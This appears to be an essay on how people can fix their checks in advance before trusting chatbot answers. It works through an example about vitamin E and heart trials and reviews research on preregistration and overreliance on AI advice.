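| Against "yes" | A large randomised trial found no significant reduction in such events |
| Against "no" | A large randomised trial found a significant reduction |
| Sources that count | Randomised trials that named these events as their main outcome in advance |
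| Sources that don't | Surveys of people who take vitamins, other measurements such as artery width, sellers' websites |
| Models | Two, from different companies, each asked once in a new conversation |
| Accept the first model's answer if | The second model agrees, at least one qualifying trial supports the answer, and none counts against it |
| Reject it if | At least one qualifying trial counts against it, and none supports it |
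| Otherwise | Ask a pharmacist or doctor |

One trial on Kaplan and Irvin's list of heart trials fits, the vitamin E part of the Women's Health Study, published in 2005. It found no significant effect on cardiovascular events or on deaths overall. The Women's Antioxidant Cardiovascular study, published in 2007, also found no significant effect, but she would have to check whether it tested vitamin E separately from other antioxidants.

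If both models answer no, she accepts the answer. If the first answers yes, she rejects it, even if it cites a survey in which people who took vitamins had healthier hearts. A trial in which vitamin E improved some other measurement wouldn't count either. The plan is most useful against results like this, which are easy to find because about half of the registered heart trials had one. Her conclusion should still be modest, because a trial without a significant effect can't rule out a small benefit. The list also covers only trials funded by one American institute, so she should look for a recent review as well.

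The list also reveals a gap in her plan. The Women's Angiographic Vitamin and Estrogen Trial doesn't qualify, because its main outcome was the width of the arteries, but it found significantly more deaths among the people receiving treatment. The oestrogen may have been the cause, but she can't tell from the list. It would be foolish to ignore the deaths because of a rule about outcomes, so she should add to her plan that she will take any sign of serious harm to a pharmacist. Adding this late does little damage, because it can only make her more careful. A late change that let her accept the answer she had hoped for would be much more suspect.

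Someone who writes the plan after reading the trials gets none of this protection. A worked example like this one can therefore show the steps but can't test them.

### Can a non-expert choose good checks?

The woman in the example had to know that randomised trials are better evidence than surveys of vitamin users. Many people don't, and a plan that relies on surveys could make them confident in the wrong answer. Testing the plan on a deliberately spoiled answer wouldn't necessarily expose this flaw, because the surveys might contradict some wrong answers and still support the wrong one about vitamin E.

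The record of preregistration suggests that someone else should look at the plan. Nearly every plan sent to the parapsychology registry needed revision, even though researchers wrote them. A librarian, nurse or accountant may need only a couple of minutes to say which sources settle a question like this, and that is much less work than checking a chatbot's whole answer.

Another option is to have a model draft the checks, but it may lack the same knowledge as the model that answers. If a new law is missing from the training text of both, one will cite the old law and the other will suggest checking the answer against that old law. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. No experiment seems to have measured how often a model's checks miss its own errors or another model's.

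It's safer to ask for the checks before any model has answered, and to ask what kind of evidence would settle the question rather than what the evidence shows. The user should then delete any check that depends on a model's opinion and add at least one from an outside source, such as the current page of the official body responsible. That page might be the only check that works for the law that neither model knows about.

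Committing to a plan might also make people stubborn. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a fictional debate about research on language, includes the argument that people who go on record with a study will defend it and read the results in its favour. That seems a real danger for someone who writes down a favourite answer. Writing down what would count against each answer should help, but not if they choose criteria that are easy to get around.

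### What a timestamp can't do

A date on a plan proves only that the plan was made before the results were known. As Lu (2026) writes in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, "The timestamp is a record, not a gate". Lu used an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could help to shrink language models, and publicly recorded the predictions beforehand. One check passed, with a correlation of 0.523 between two measurements. Lu later discovered that, on average, 84% of the positions in some of the data were meaningless filler. Without the filler, the correlation was 0.047. Although the check was preregistered, its original result meant nothing because the data were wrong.

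A user can make the same mistake by checking a claim against an out-of-date edition or another country's law. They should correct the error even if the plan didn't allow for it, and record the correction.

Even very detailed plans leave gaps. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, fixed 27 criteria in advance for a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, and sealed the plan with several independent timestamps. Two registered analyses then gave estimates of one effect that differed by a factor of about ten, and the plan had no rule for choosing between them. The overall verdict didn't depend on the choice, because the theory failed most of the criteria under both analyses. A gap like this could easily matter for a user whose two sources disagree, so the user's plan should say which source takes priority, or that a disagreement means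 asking an expert.

### No direct test so far

No published trial appears to have tested whether non-experts judge a model's answers better when they choose their checks before seeing the answers. The case for doing so rests on indirect evidence, some of which is discouraging.

The most relevant support comes from *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. Although 87% of them used at least one fact-checking tool, visiting more web pages didn't predict better accuracy. Many saw the chatbot's answer first and then looked for pages that matched it. Choosing sources before seeing the answer should make that harder, but the study didn't test this.

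*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that tested three other measures: a permanent warning, highlighting of words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. Some participants grew more confident after making bad decisions.

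The closest test of this idea is an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which giving freelancers a model-written list of things to look up didn't make them more accurate. But the freelancers had already seen the answer, and they weren't required to commit to a rule for deciding. A proper test would randomly assign people to write their checks before or after seeing the answer, use questions with known answers, and measure both overreliance and underreliance.
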